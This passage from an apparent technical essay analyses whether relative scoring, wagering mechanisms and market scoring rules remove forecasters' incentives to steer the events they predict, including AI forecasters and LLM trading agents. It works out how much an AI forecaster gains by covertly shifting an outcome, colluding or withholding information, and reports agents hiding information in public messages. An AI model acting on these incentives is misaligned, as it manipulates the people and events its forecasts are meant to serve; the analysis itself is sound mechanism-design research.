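Scoring against an informed rival also distinguishes research from influence, which earn the same reward under absolute scoring. In the earlier example, research that moved a 30% estimate to 10% or 50% was worth 0.04 on average. It is worth the same under relative scoring, because the forecaster's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.04 if the rival hasn't done the research, and from −0.04 to 0 if the rival has. But if the forecaster lowers the event's chance to 10% and the rival knows about it, both report 10% and neither gains.

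Hudson extends the comparison to any number of forecasters by giving each one its own score minus the average score of its rivals. These rewards, called the zero-sum joint score, add up to zero. Assuming that every forecaster knows the true chances, Hudson proves that each has an expected score of zero in any equilibrium, meaning any set of reports where no forecaster can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. With two forecasters, either can guarantee itself zero by copying the other, so neither expects less than zero in equilibrium. Since the rewards add up to zero, neither can expect more. This argument works even when the forecasts affect the event, because a copied forecast earns the same score as the original on every outcome. As Hudson puts it, a forecaster who shifts the outcomes in its own favor benefits its rivals equally.

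Metaculus uses a score of this form. Its Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else who forecast the question, so the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. The site limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so Peer scores on those questions range from −691 to +691. Metaculus did not design the score to make forecasters indifferent to outcomes. Its users don't all have the same information, so their Peer scores on a question are rarely all zero. The site's Community Prediction, a median of the users' forecasts, has a positive Peer score because it is more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

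### A rival who disagrees

Suppose two forecasters have reported p₁ and p₂ and can no longer change their reports. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster's expected reward is 2(p₁ − p₂)(q − m), so its stake in the outcome is

2(p₁ − p₂).

The second forecaster has an equal and opposite stake in the outcome. If the first reports 0.7 and the second 0.5, raising the event's chance by ten percentage points raises the first forecaster's expected score by 0.04 and lowers the second's by the same amount.

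Under relative scoring, the stakes shrink as the two forecasts get closer. Forecasters who report 0.90 and 0.88 have stakes of 0.80 and 0.76 under absolute scoring, so both gain if the event becomes more likely. Under relative scoring, their stakes are 0.04 and −0.04, so each has only a small interest in the outcome and together they have none. This is an improvement if the forecasters have similar means of influencing the event. If only one of them can influence it, only that forecaster's stake matters, because the other can't act on its opposite stake.

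Relative scoring can also increase a forecaster's stake in the outcome. A forecaster who reports 0.9 against a rival's 0.2 has a stake of 1.4, compared with 0.8 under absolute scoring. The stake grows whenever the forecaster's report is farther from its rival's than from 0.5. Two forecasters who disagree also both expect to gain. If they report 0.7 and 0.5, and each believes its own number, each expects to gain 0.04. Both would then have reason to influence the event, in opposite directions.

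How closely the forecasters must agree depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score, the stake is the difference between their log odds, log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂)). Reports of 99.9% and 99% give a Brier stake of 0.018 but a log stake of 2.3. That is still well below the log stake of 6.9 that a forecaster reporting 99.9% would have under absolute scoring. A developer who uses the log score for very likely or unlikely events would need forecasters who agree closely on the odds, not just to within a percentage point.

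With several rivals, a forecaster's Brier stake is twice the difference between its report and the average of theirs. Disagreement among the rivals raises their average error, and so the forecaster's reward, by the variance of their reports. This increase doesn't depend on the event's chance, so the disagreement doesn't affect the stake.

### When the forecast moves the event

The harder case is a forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts. Hold the rival at a fixed point, so that b = f(b), and let the first forecaster report b + d. Suppose that this moves the event's chance by βd, where β is the first forecaster's own influence. The rival is now off by βd and the first forecaster by (1 − β)d, so the first forecaster's expected relative Brier score is

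(βd)² − ((1 − β)d)² = d²(2β − 1).

If β is below one half, this is negative for every d other than zero, and honesty is the best reply to an honest rival. The forecaster wins the bet only if the event's chance ends up on its side of the midpoint between the two reports, so to gain from misreporting, it would have to move the chance more than halfway from the rival's forecast to its own. When forecasts are self-defeating, β is negative and the forecaster loses even more by misreporting.

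For the event with a base chance of 0.3 and an influence of 0.2, announcing 0.3 + d changes the absolute Brier score by −0.08d − 0.60d². Scoring against a rival who announces 0.3 cancels the term proportional to d, leaving a change of −0.60d². Announcing 0.233, which gained 0.0027 under absolute scoring, now loses 0.0027.

This result does not depend on the Brier score. With the rival's report held fixed, the derivative of the expected relative score with respect to p is

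g′(p)(f(p) − p) + [g(p) − g(b)]f′(p).

Under absolute scoring, the second term was g(p)f′(p), the forecaster's stake multiplied by its influence. Relative scoring subtracts the rival's stake from the forecaster's own, so this term is zero when the two reports agree. That leaves the first term, which pulls the report towards the chance it produces. If two forecasters make the same report, strictly between 0 and 1, and it is not a fixed point, at least one of them can gain by changing its report slightly. For any smooth, strictly proper rule with positive curvature, the reward for a small departure d from a fixed point is approximately half the curvature times d²(2β − 1), so the threshold for β is still one half.

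Relative scoring also helps with questions that have three or more possible answers, for which Oesterheld and colleagues showed that no proper absolute rule can guarantee small errors. Let d now be the square root of the summed squared changes in the report, and suppose that the distribution of outcomes never moves by more than βd, measured the same way. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's gain against a rival at a fixed point is then at most d²(2β − 1). If β is below one half, this bound is negative for any change in the report, so honesty is again exactly optimal.

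β depends on which forecasts people see. If they respond to one published forecast with a total influence of α, its forecaster has β = α. If they respond to the average of n forecasts, each forecaster has β = α/n. With two forecasts, β is α/2, so honesty is the best reply for any α below 1. If β is above one half, a forecaster does better the further its forecast is from its rival's. With β = 0.7 and a rival at 0.3, announcing that the event is certain raises its chance to 79% and gives the forecaster an expected score of 0.196.

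Hudson tested the cancellation in the artificial decision problem described earlier, in which ordinary training taught a forecaster to steer a decision maker towards predictable actions. In one version, Hudson subtracted an identical copy's score from the model's and treated the copy's forecast as a constant when computing the training update, which removes the second term of the derivative. Another version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. In both versions, accuracy rose for the chosen actions and across all actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving where they had levelled off under ordinary training. The dropout version matters more in practice because it suggests that the cancellation can still work when the two forecasts differ slightly.

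Under relative scoring, every fixed point gives the same expected score, because two honest forecasters at the same fixed point both expect zero. In the bank-run example, absolute Brier scoring gave −0.09 at the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 and −0.24 at 0.6, while relative scoring gives 0 at all three.

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 score equally, but they are not equally stable. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasts and depositors respond to it. If the rival reports 0.9, a forecaster who reports 0 lowers the average to 0.45 and the chance of a run to about 41%. That is closer to 0 than to 0.9, so the forecaster scores 0.064. Even a small departure improves the forecaster's score when the rival reports 0.6, but no departure does when the rival reports 0.1, and two forecasts of 0.1 are the only equilibrium. This favorable result depends on the numbers in the example. One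 forecaster can pull the average from 0.9 to below 0.6, the tipping point between calm and panic, but cannot raise it from 0.1 to above 0.6. With a lower tipping point, panic could have been the stable outcome.

There may also be no fixed point for the rival to report, meaning no forecast that would still be accurate once people responded to it. In the distancing example of Boeken and colleagues, any forecast of an epidemic wave makes itself wrong. Relative scoring can't make an accurate forecast possible in such a case.

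### What the cancellation requires

G(q) cancels only if the scorer marks both forecasts on the same realised outcome. If a developer instead rewards a forecaster for beating its own past average, or a rival's score on other questions, the number subtracted does not change with q, so the forecaster keeps the whole incentive to make the event predictable.

The baseline must also not move with the forecaster's report unless the event itself changes. Suppose the true chance is fixed at 0.3 and the rival starts at 0.5 but moves halfway towards whatever the forecaster reports. An honest report of 0.3 brings the rival to 0.4 and earns 0.01. A report of 0.367 is less accurate but keeps the rival further from the truth, at 0.433, and earns 0.013. Separate and secret reports would prevent this. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for an initial period on many tournament questions, for the related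 reason that people could otherwise get decent scores by copying it.

A rival helps if it changes its forecast because the chance of the event has changed. Suppose it sees the announcement p, works out the resulting chance f(p) and reports that. Its error is then zero, and the first forecaster's expected reward is −D(f(p), p). This reward is highest at a fixed point, where f(p) = p, however strongly the announcement influences the event, so the threshold of one half no longer applies.

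Finally, the gap in accuracy between the baseline and the forecaster must be the same for every distribution of outcomes that the forecaster could bring about. The gap need not be zero. For example, a rival who always reports five points too high gives an honest forecaster a constant Brier reward of 0.0025. The threshold of one half exists because a rival who has already reported can't meet this requirement exactly. When the event's probability changes, the rival's forecast becomes slightly wrong, and the forecaster gains the rival's squared error, (βd)².

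The requirement fails more seriously when a forecaster can act in secret. Suppose both forecasters would report 0.3, but one covertly raises the event's chance to 0.9 and reports 0.9. Its rival doesn't know this and still reports 0.3, so the rival's forecast serves as a fixed baseline. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster expects to beat its rival by 0.36, the same margin as if it had learned through research that the chance was already 0.9.

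## Do weighted-score wagering mechanisms remove the incentive?

Economists used relative scoring in betting games long before anyone proposed it for AI. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) presents a rule for paying several forecasters of one event, designed so that each reports honestly. Each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the others' average score, so the worse forecasters pay the better ones. Hudson's zero-sum joint score has the same formula.

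The rule has two practical weaknesses. Every forecaster must risk the same amount, and a forecaster can earn more by entering twice. Suppose a forecaster outscores each of two rivals by L. If it enters once, it earns L. If it enters twice, each entry is scored against an average that includes the other, so each earns 2L/3 and the forecaster collects 4L/3. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (Johnstone, 2007) adapted the rule to unequal wagers, but honest reporting was then no longer the best strategy.

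Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, fixed both weaknesses with the weighted-score wagering mechanism. Each forecaster puts down a wager w and then reports a probability. Once the outcome is known, its net payoff is

w × (own score − wager-weighted average of everyone's scores).

The scores must lie between 0 and 1 so that no forecaster can lose more than it wagered. Adding 1 to the Brier score puts it in this range, and the added 1 cancels when scores are subtracted.

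The average includes the forecaster's own score, which seems to complicate its incentives. Let W be the total of all wagers, s the forecaster's score and a the wager-weighted average of the other scores. The forecaster's own score makes up a share w/W of the full average, so the payoff is

w[s − (w/W)s − (1 − w/W)a] = w(1 − w/W)(s − a).

This is the forecaster's lead over the others, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the wagers. With the wagers fixed, the forecaster's report affects only s. If the score is strictly proper, the forecaster therefore does best by reporting its true belief, whatever the others do.

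Suppose three forecasters report 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and wager 1, 1 and 2. If the event happens, their Brier scores are −0.04, −0.16 and −0.25, and the weighted average is (−0.04 − 0.16 − 0.50)/4 = −0.175. The first forecaster earns 1 × (−0.04 + 0.175) = 0.135. The table gives each forecaster's payoff if the event happens, its payoff if the event doesn't happen, and the difference between the two, which is its stake in the outcome.

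| Report | Wager | Payoff if the event happens | Payoff if it does not | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.135 | −0.265 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.150 | 0.250 | −0.40 |

Each payoff column adds up to zero, which is called budget balance. The mechanism is also individually rational, meaning that an honest forecaster never expects to lose, because under its own beliefs no other report has a better expected score. Normality means that a forecaster expects to earn less when a rival's report improves. Splitting a wager between two names does not change the total payoff.

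Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2015) prove in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* that the Brier version is essentially the only smooth, budget-balanced mechanism that treats all forecasters alike, pays a forecaster more when their report is closer to the truth and less when rivals' reports are closer, pays the same total when a wager is split, and depends only on the proportions between wagers. The only possible variation is a constant that shrinks all the transfers.

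### Agreement removes the stake and the pay

G(q) cancels here, as it does in the difference between any two scores of the same event. For equally informed, honest forecasters with fixed wagers, the mechanism therefore removes the incentive to make the event predictable. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest, because under the Brier score a forecaster who misreports by e lowers its expected payoff by w(1 − w/W)e².

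A weighted-score wagering mechanism pays nothing to forecasters who all give the same forecast. A forecaster who spends money on research recovers the cost only if its rivals know less, so a client who wants several well-informed forecasters has to add a subsidy. Lambert and colleagues suggest two ways to add one, which have different effects on the incentive to steer outcomes.

The client can add a lump sum to the pot. If two informed forecasters wager 1 each and the client adds 2, each earns 1 whatever happens, so neither has a stake in the outcome. But a large lump sum also attracts people who know little. Alternatively, the client can bet on its own prior estimate, which deters anyone less informed than the client. This estimate is a fixed baseline, though, so it gives both forecasters a reason to push the event's chance away from it. If the client wagers 2 on an estimate of 0.3 and the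 event's chance is q, each forecaster expects to earn 0.5(q − 0.3)², which is zero at q = 0.3 and 0.245 if the event becomes certain.

Forecasters who disagree have a stake in the outcome even without a subsidy. Under the Brier score, a forecaster's stake is 2w(p − p̄), where p is its report and p̄ is the wager-weighted average of all reports (0.6 in the table). The forecaster who reported 0.5 would have no stake under absolute Brier scoring, but here it earns 0.40 more if the event does not happen.

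### Forecasters who learn from each other

The honesty result assumes that forecasters have immutable beliefs, meaning they would not change their minds if they learned what the others reported. Without this assumption, it is hard to explain why anyone takes part. Under Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem, rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know this about each other, will not bet against each other for money, because each would take the other's willingness to bet as a sign that they know something. Lambert and colleagues reply that people do bet in zero-sum markets, because they start from different beliefs or are overconfident.

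This makes the mechanism's protection against steering hard to use. Forecasters with the same information have no stake in the outcome and no reason to bet, while those who expect to profit usually do so because they disagree, which gives them a stake. Copies of one AI model with the same information come close to the first case, and models from competing developers may be closer to the second. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur et al., 2014) gives an example where immutable beliefs are plausible, in which companies' algorithms bet within milliseconds on whether a web user will respond to an advertisement.

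If forecasters do learn from each other, honesty is no longer exactly optimal. The factor w(1 − w/W) depends on the total wagered, and the total may be related to the outcome. Lambert and colleagues work through a case with three players and an event that has an even chance:

- One player knows nothing, bets for entertainment and wagers the minimum, 1.
- Another always knows the outcome and wagers the maximum, 10.
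- The third sometimes learns that the event will not happen. It then wagers 10, and otherwise stays out.

The uninformed player believes the event has a 50% chance of happening, but its best report is 42/85, or about 49%. The pot is largest when the event will not happen, and an error loses the player more when the pot is larger, so the player lowers its report to be more accurate in those cases. The bias is small, and its upper limit is inversely proportional to the number of participants.

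### Profit without a stake

In the table, the forecaster who reported 0.6 earned 0.015 whichever outcome occurred. The other two reports, weighted by their wagers, average exactly 0.6. Chen and colleagues show that a forecaster can make such a riskless profit, called arbitrage, whenever the other forecasters disagree with each other.

To illustrate their result, suppose two rivals report 0.2 and 0.8 and all wagers equal 1. If the event happens, the rivals score −0.64 and −0.04, an average of −0.34. A forecaster who reports 0.5 scores −0.25, beats that average by 0.09 and earns (2/3) × 0.09 = 0.06. If the event does not happen, the rivals' scores swap and the forecaster again earns 0.06. Any report between about 0.417 and 0.583 avoids a loss either way.

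Suppose the rivals' reports have a weighted average m and variance v. A forecaster who honestly reports p expects, by its own belief, to earn

w(1 − w/W)[(p − m)² + v].

The first term is the profit from disagreeing with the rivals' average, and it gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. The variance term is the arbitrage profit, which is the same for both outcomes and so gives no reason to influence the event. The problem with arbitrage is that it pays forecasters for reporting a probability in the middle of their rivals' reports, whether or not they are informed.

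A forecaster that maximises its expected payoff still does best by reporting honestly, because it expects to earn more from the bet it believes in than from the safe one. A forecaster seeking arbitrage would also have to guess its rivals' average report, since everyone reports at the same time. A developer who runs all the forecasters could easily calculate that average.

Chen and colleagues' no-arbitrage mechanisms compare the forecaster's score with the score of one combined report instead of with an average of scores. For the Brier score, the combined report can be the rivals' average, which removes v from the formula, and the operator keeps the difference. With reports of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the operator makes 0.09 whatever happens. This gives up normality, because a rival who improves its own report can pull the combined report further from the truth. The forecasters' stakes do not change.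 *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) addresses a different complaint, that forecasters risk only a small part of their wagers (the largest loss in the table was 26.5% of a wager). Its lottery version turns a forecaster's share of the pot into a chance of winning the whole pot, which leaves average payoffs and stakes unchanged. A second family, surrogate wagering mechanisms, uses adjusted scores that still work when the recorded outcome may be wrong.

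### Wagers between language models

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. They want to combine several models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is likely to do best on each question, without looking inside the models or at their private information. Each model reports a probability distribution and a wager, and the wagers serve as the weights.

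The weighted-score mechanism is poorly suited to this because its best wager is usually all or nothing. A forecaster who expects to beat the average should bet as much as the rules permit, and one who expects to lose should bet zero. Luo and colleagues therefore change the payoff to

w(s − b − cw),

where s is the model's own score, b is a baseline that depends only on the other models' reports and wagers, and c is a positive constant. They call b a leave-one-out baseline. The last term is a cost that grows with the square of the wager.

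Honest prediction is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other models do. This holds for any positive wager, even for models that would revise their beliefs on seeing the others' reports. The score is now multiplied by w, which the model sets itself, so the total wagered no longer biases its report as it did for the uninformed player above.

The tradeoff is that the mechanism is no longer budget-balanced. The operator can lose money when a model that wagered a lot is right and models that wagered little are wrong, because the losers don't put in enough to pay the winner. The loss is at most the square of the scoring rule's range, divided by 4c, however many models take part. In the experiments, the range is 1 and c is one half, so the maximum loss is 0.5 per question.

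The baseline can be either the average of the other models' scores, which allows arbitrage, or the score of their average prediction, which prevents arbitrage but loses normality. The two versions performed about equally well.

The experiments used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. Luo and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to set a wager from the model's internal state. In one test on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, all participants were copies of one medical model, and only one copy, chosen at random, received the relevant abstract. That model answers 87.6% of questions correctly with the abstract and 63.1% without it. The table compares the accuracy of a plain average, the wager-weighted average (with the score-averaging baseline) and a central method that uses every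 model's internal state.

| Test | Plain average | Wagers | Central method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies, one sees the abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| PubMedQA, four different models, one sees the abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| The same, with another model given an irrelevant abstract | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions), four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
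| MMLU (general knowledge), four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The gains are largest when one participant clearly knows more than the others. On MMLU, the best single model, Gemma 2, scored 87.2%, slightly more than the group.

The test closest to forecasting used BayesX, a synthetic dataset in which evidence often makes a good forecast less certain. Only one of four copies of Gemma 2 saw the evidence, and it always received the largest weight, although it was often the least confident. The combined forecast's divergence from the correct probabilities, measured by the log score's version of D, was 0.02, compared with 0.26 for a plain average and 0.61 for an average weighted by each copy's confidence. With twelve copies, the divergence rose to 0.13, compared with 0.49 for the plain average.

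The payoffs were less encouraging, with all four models losing money on average on MMLU, although for two of them, including Gemma 2, the loss was within the margin of error. In theory, a model that wagers well should not lose money on average, since it can always wager nothing. On MedMCQA, Gemma 2 lost 0.0093 per question. It lost about half as much after Luo and colleagues calibrated its predictions, so the mechanism rewards better calibration.

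These experiments show that models can learn how much to bet. They do not test whether models report honestly when rewarded, because the predictions came from frozen models that could not learn to misreport. They also do not test whether models would steer outcomes, because the questions had fixed answers. In the theory, too, the state of the world determines the outcome, and a model chooses only a report and a wager. The proof of honesty relies on the model being unable to affect the outcome, because it assumes that the model's belief about the outcome is the same whatever the model reports.

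### What steering would earn

Write A for a model's expected advantage, the amount by which it expects its score to exceed the baseline. Its expected payoff is wA − cw². This is highest at w = A/(2c), where it equals

A²/(2c) − A²/(4c) = A²/(4c).

A model with no advantage should wager nothing and will earn nothing, so steering that every model can see does not pay.

If a model steers an event secretly, its reward rises steeply with the size of the change. Suppose all the models would otherwise report 0.3, and one secretly raises the event's probability to q, reports q and wagers optimally. Under the Brier score its advantage is (q − 0.3)², so its reward is (q − 0.3)⁴/(4c). With c at one half, raising the probability to 0.4 earns only 0.00005, while raising it to 0.9 earns about 0.065. An increase six times as large earns 1,296 times as much. If influencing events takes effort or risks detection,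 the mechanism discourages small interventions but leaves large ones comparatively attractive.

Squaring the advantage also makes steering worth more to a model that is already ahead. An extra 0.1 of advantage is worth 0.005 to a model level with its rivals and 0.035 to one that leads by 0.3, because the leader has a larger wager. The same applies to an extra 0.1 gained by research.

Both mechanisms limit how much a steerer can win. In the weighted-score mechanism, if the steerer wagers w and its rivals wager R in total, the factor w(1 − w/W) equals wR/(w + R), which stays below R however much the steerer bets. If the rivals have wagered 3 in total, a wager of 1 gives a factor of 0.75 and a wager of 100 gives 2.91. In Luo and colleagues' mechanism, the quadratic cost sets the limit. With c at one half, no model's expected winnings can exceed 0.5 per question, and a larger c lowers that limit.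 But a larger c also shrinks the wagers, which reduces the penalty for misreporting.

Letting models choose their wagers can also remove their incentive to report honestly. With fixed wagers, equally informed forecasters break even if they are honest and lose if they misreport. If they can choose, their best wager is zero, and a model that wagers zero receives zero whatever it reports. This removes its incentive to steer outcomes as well. Luo and colleagues expect that models will keep betting in practice, because updates and changing questions prevent them from learning exactly how large their advantage is.

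Wagers also determine how much each report counts in the published forecast, which matters if people respond to it. Averaging two forecasts equally halves each forecaster's influence, which can keep it below the threshold of one half, but unequal wagers can push one forecaster's influence back above it. In the earlier case, the base chance was 0.3 and the influence was 0.7. If the rivals report 0.3 with tiny wagers, as equally informed models should, a model that reports certainty with a much larger wager sets the published forecast almost alone. Its advantage is then nearly the 0.196 it would have if only its own forecast were published. With c at one half, it earns about 0.019, while an honest report would earn nothing.

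## Do market scoring rules remove the incentive?

A market scoring rule takes forecasts one after another, whereas wagering mechanisms collect them all at once. Each trader sees the current forecast before deciding whether to change it. Hanson (2003) proposed the rule in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* as a cross between a betting market and a scoring rule. A betting market needs at least two people who want to bet on the same question, so it fails when only one person knows anything about the question. A scoring rule works with one forecaster, but several forecasters give several answers, and there is no agreed way to combine them.

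Hanson's market always shows a single forecast, which anyone may replace. A trader who replaces p with p′ receives

S(p′, x) − S(p, x)

after the outcome x. In effect, each trader takes over the scoring rule and pays the previous trader's score. A trader who trades only once and can't affect the event has no control over the subtracted score, so a strictly proper rule makes its true belief the best report.

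### The logarithmic version

The popular logarithmic version multiplies the log score by a constant b, which sets the size of the stakes (and is not the baseline b of earlier sections). A trader who changes the probability of the actual outcome from p to p′ receives b log(p′/p) (*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, 2010).

Traders can also treat the market as a shop that sells shares. A share in an outcome pays 1 if that outcome happens and nothing otherwise. If traders have so far bought sᵢ shares in outcome i, the price of the next small amount is

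pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/b) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/b),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The prices add up to 1 and serve as the market's forecast. To price a larger purchase, the market maker, the program that sells the shares, uses the cost function C = b log Σₖ e^(sₖ/b), which Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, describe as the capital stored in the market maker. A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C.

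On a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.5, a trader who buys 138.6 shares in the event raises the price to 0.8 and pays 91.6. If the event happens, the shares pay 138.6, for a profit of 47.0, which is 100 log(0.8/0.5). If it does not, the profit is −91.6, which is 100 log(0.2/0.5).

Market scoring rules can also use other proper scores. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) prefers the logarithmic score because a bet on event A given event B then leaves the probability of B unchanged. With three or more outcomes, no other rule has this property.

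### The subsidy carries the incentive

Suppose one trader moves the price from 0.5 to 0.6 and another moves it from 0.6 to 0.8, with b = 1. If the event happens, they earn log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 and log(0.8/0.6) = 0.288. The total is 0.470, exactly what a single trader would have earned by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8. The intermediate price of 0.6 cancels because one trader receives its score and the other pays it. However many trades there are, the payments add up to

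S(last forecast, x) − S(opening forecast, x).

Hanson (2007) notes that traders as a group can earn only what they could earn with one report to the equivalent scoring rule. Their combined profit is measured against the opening forecast, which is fixed, so as a group they gain by moving the event's chance away from it. The patron, the person or organisation that funds the market, pays this profit. The table gives the traders' combined expected profit, as a multiple of b, if the last price equals the event's true chance.

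| True chance of the event | Opening price 0.5 | Opening price 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 1.758 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 2.303 |

With an opening price of 0.5, traders who push the event's chance from 0.5 to 0.9 gain a total of 0.368b, and traders who make it certain gain 0.693b, which is also the most the patron can lose. For n outcomes with equal opening prices, the maximum loss is b log n.

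Hanson advises patrons to open the market at their own beliefs, which minimises the expected subsidy. For an event that the patron considers 1% likely, the expected subsidy is then at most 0.056b. This calculation assumes that traders cannot change the event's probability. Traders who can cause the event collect 4.6b, about 82 times as much.

Each trader's share of the profit depends on the order of trades. If the first trader moves the price all the way to the true chance, an equally informed trader who arrives later cannot expect to profit from trading further. The later trader is like a forecaster scored against an honest, informed rival. It has an incentive to influence the event only if it can do so before the price responds. For example, if the price is 0.3 and a trader secretly raises the event's chance to 0.9 before moving the price there, it expects to earn 0.794b.

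A trader's stake in the outcome is the number of shares it holds, which equals b times the change it made in the log odds. A trader who moves the price from 0.90 to 0.91 has a stake of only 0.116b, while a lone forecaster reporting 0.91 under an absolute log score scaled by b would have a stake of 2.31b. But if the market opened at 0.5 and now stands at 0.91, its traders have a combined stake of 2.31b. A market scoring rule therefore divides a single forecaster's stake among many traders without reducing the total, which helps if influencing the event takes each of them effort or money and they can't coordinate.

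### Trading without a subsidy

In a market without a subsidy, traders can't profit as a group by making the event more predictable. On Polymarket, for example, traders buy from and sell to each other, so before fees every gain is another trader's loss.

Without the subsidy, well-informed traders have little reason to take part. By the no-trade theorem, rational traders with the same starting beliefs won't bet against each other for money. Hanson (2003) calls this the irrational participation problem and presents the subsidy as the solution. Shrinking the subsidy doesn't solve the problem, since halving the subsidy parameter b halves both the reward for steering the event and the reward for researching it.

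When people bet in a market even though it has no subsidy, the money they lose can pay for an informed trader's research, as a subsidy would. That money can equally go to a trader who arranges the outcome.

A patron could instead keep the subsidy and change the payments so that no participant gains from harming the patron. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, show that with n participants, the patron may then have to pay on the order of n times as much as it would without this guarantee. Roughly, any participant might be able to do harm, so the patron must pay each one enough to outweigh what it could gain by doing so, whereas an ordinary market scoring rule splits one subsidy among them all.

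### Holding back information

*Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) points out that even when nobody can affect the event, honest trading is best only for traders who ignore how a trade changes their profits from later trades. Traders who may return to the market sometimes do better by waiting.

Suppose an event happens only if two independent conditions both hold, and each has an even chance of holding. Trader A knows whether the first holds, and trader B knows whether the second does. The price opens at 0.25, and they trade in the order A, B, A. If A trades honestly on its first turn, it moves the price to 0.5 if its condition holds and to 0 if it doesn't, earning 0.216b on average. If A waits, B trades first. Half the time B's condition fails, the price drops to 0, and A earns nothing. Otherwise the price rises to 0.5, and A earns 0.693b by moving it to 0 or 1. Waiting therefore earns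 A 0.347b on average, but in the meantime A leaves the market at a price it knows is wrong.

A gains by waiting here because A's information is worth more once B's is public. When traders' information overlaps, the incentive is to trade early instead. If A and B had read the same document, whoever traded first would take the whole profit. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves more generally that if each trader's information is worth less the more the others have revealed (in a strict technical sense), then in every equilibrium all traders reveal what they know at their first opportunity, whatever the order of trading. AI forecasters that search the same news are probably closer to this case, while systems with access to different private data could gain by waiting.

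AI agents already trade with real money. In May 2026 the broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). Galanis gave language models private clues and let them trade in groups of three in 1,772 markets that used the logarithmic rule. In theory, the price should reach the truth on these kinds of question even if traders are strategic. The median price of the correct answer was close to 1 in the two easier kinds of market, 0.73 in the hard kind, and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. In April 2026, later markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on all but the hardest kind.

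The agents also wrote public messages to each other and private notes to themselves. In 99% of the markets, their public messages were, on average, shorter than their notes and left out information. They did not seem to plan this well. In markets of nine rounds, they became more open in rounds three and six, as if the game were about to end, and then became secretive again. Instructions to maximise profit over all rounds made no difference. The agents could not affect the answers, so the experiment did not test whether they would have done so for profit.

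### Bringing about the outcome of a bet

Economists distinguish price manipulation, which means trading to move the price, from outcome manipulation, which means acting to change the event. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) was apparently the first formal analysis of outcome manipulation. In its model, employees bet with each other, without a subsidy, on whether their company will finish a project on time, and each can also spend effort on helping or hindering the project.

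In their model, traders who hold shares in the project's success help it, and those who bet against it hinder it. Traders who start with the same beliefs take no position, so they do neither, which matches the result for equally informed rivals under relative scoring. Traders who disagree waste effort working against each other, and their efforts usually don't cancel out.

Each trader's effort depends on the gap between its belief and the price. Suppose that, with everyone's efforts taken into account, an optimist gives the project a 50% chance and a pessimist gives it 10%. If they are equally averse to risk, the price is the average of their beliefs in log odds, which is 25%. The optimist's gap is 25 percentage points and the pessimist's is 15, so the optimist works harder and the project becomes more likely to succeed. At prices above 50%, the pessimist works harder. Together, their efforts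 push the event towards even odds, the opposite of what absolute scoring rewards. This result depends on Ottaviani and Sørensen's assumption that a given effort changes the log odds by a fixed amount, and so moves the probability most for a trader who believes the chance is near one half.

A subsidy gives traders a reason to cooperate instead. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies two traders, Alice and Bob, whose votes decide the outcome. Each has a private opinion, yes or no. Alice trades first in a subsidised market that opens at 0.5, and then Bob may trade. Afterwards both vote, and each share pays 1 if both vote yes, 0.5 if they split and nothing if both vote no.

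If Alice has raised the price, she earns the most by voting yes, whatever her opinion. Suppose she has raised it to 0.8 under the logarithmic rule with b = 1. Bob can vote yes and move the price to 1, which earns him log(1/0.8) = 0.223. Or he can vote no, which makes the shares worth one half, and move the price back to 0.5, which also earns him 0.223. If Alice leaves the price between 0.5 and 0.8, Bob earns more by voting yes, and if she leaves it above 0.8, he earns more by voting no.

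Alice can therefore stop at 0.8 and invite Bob to join her. She earns 0.470 and he earns 0.223, which add up to the entire subsidy of 0.693. The final price is perfectly accurate, but the outcome no longer depends on Bob's opinion, and Alice's opinion affects it only by informing her guess about which way Bob leans.

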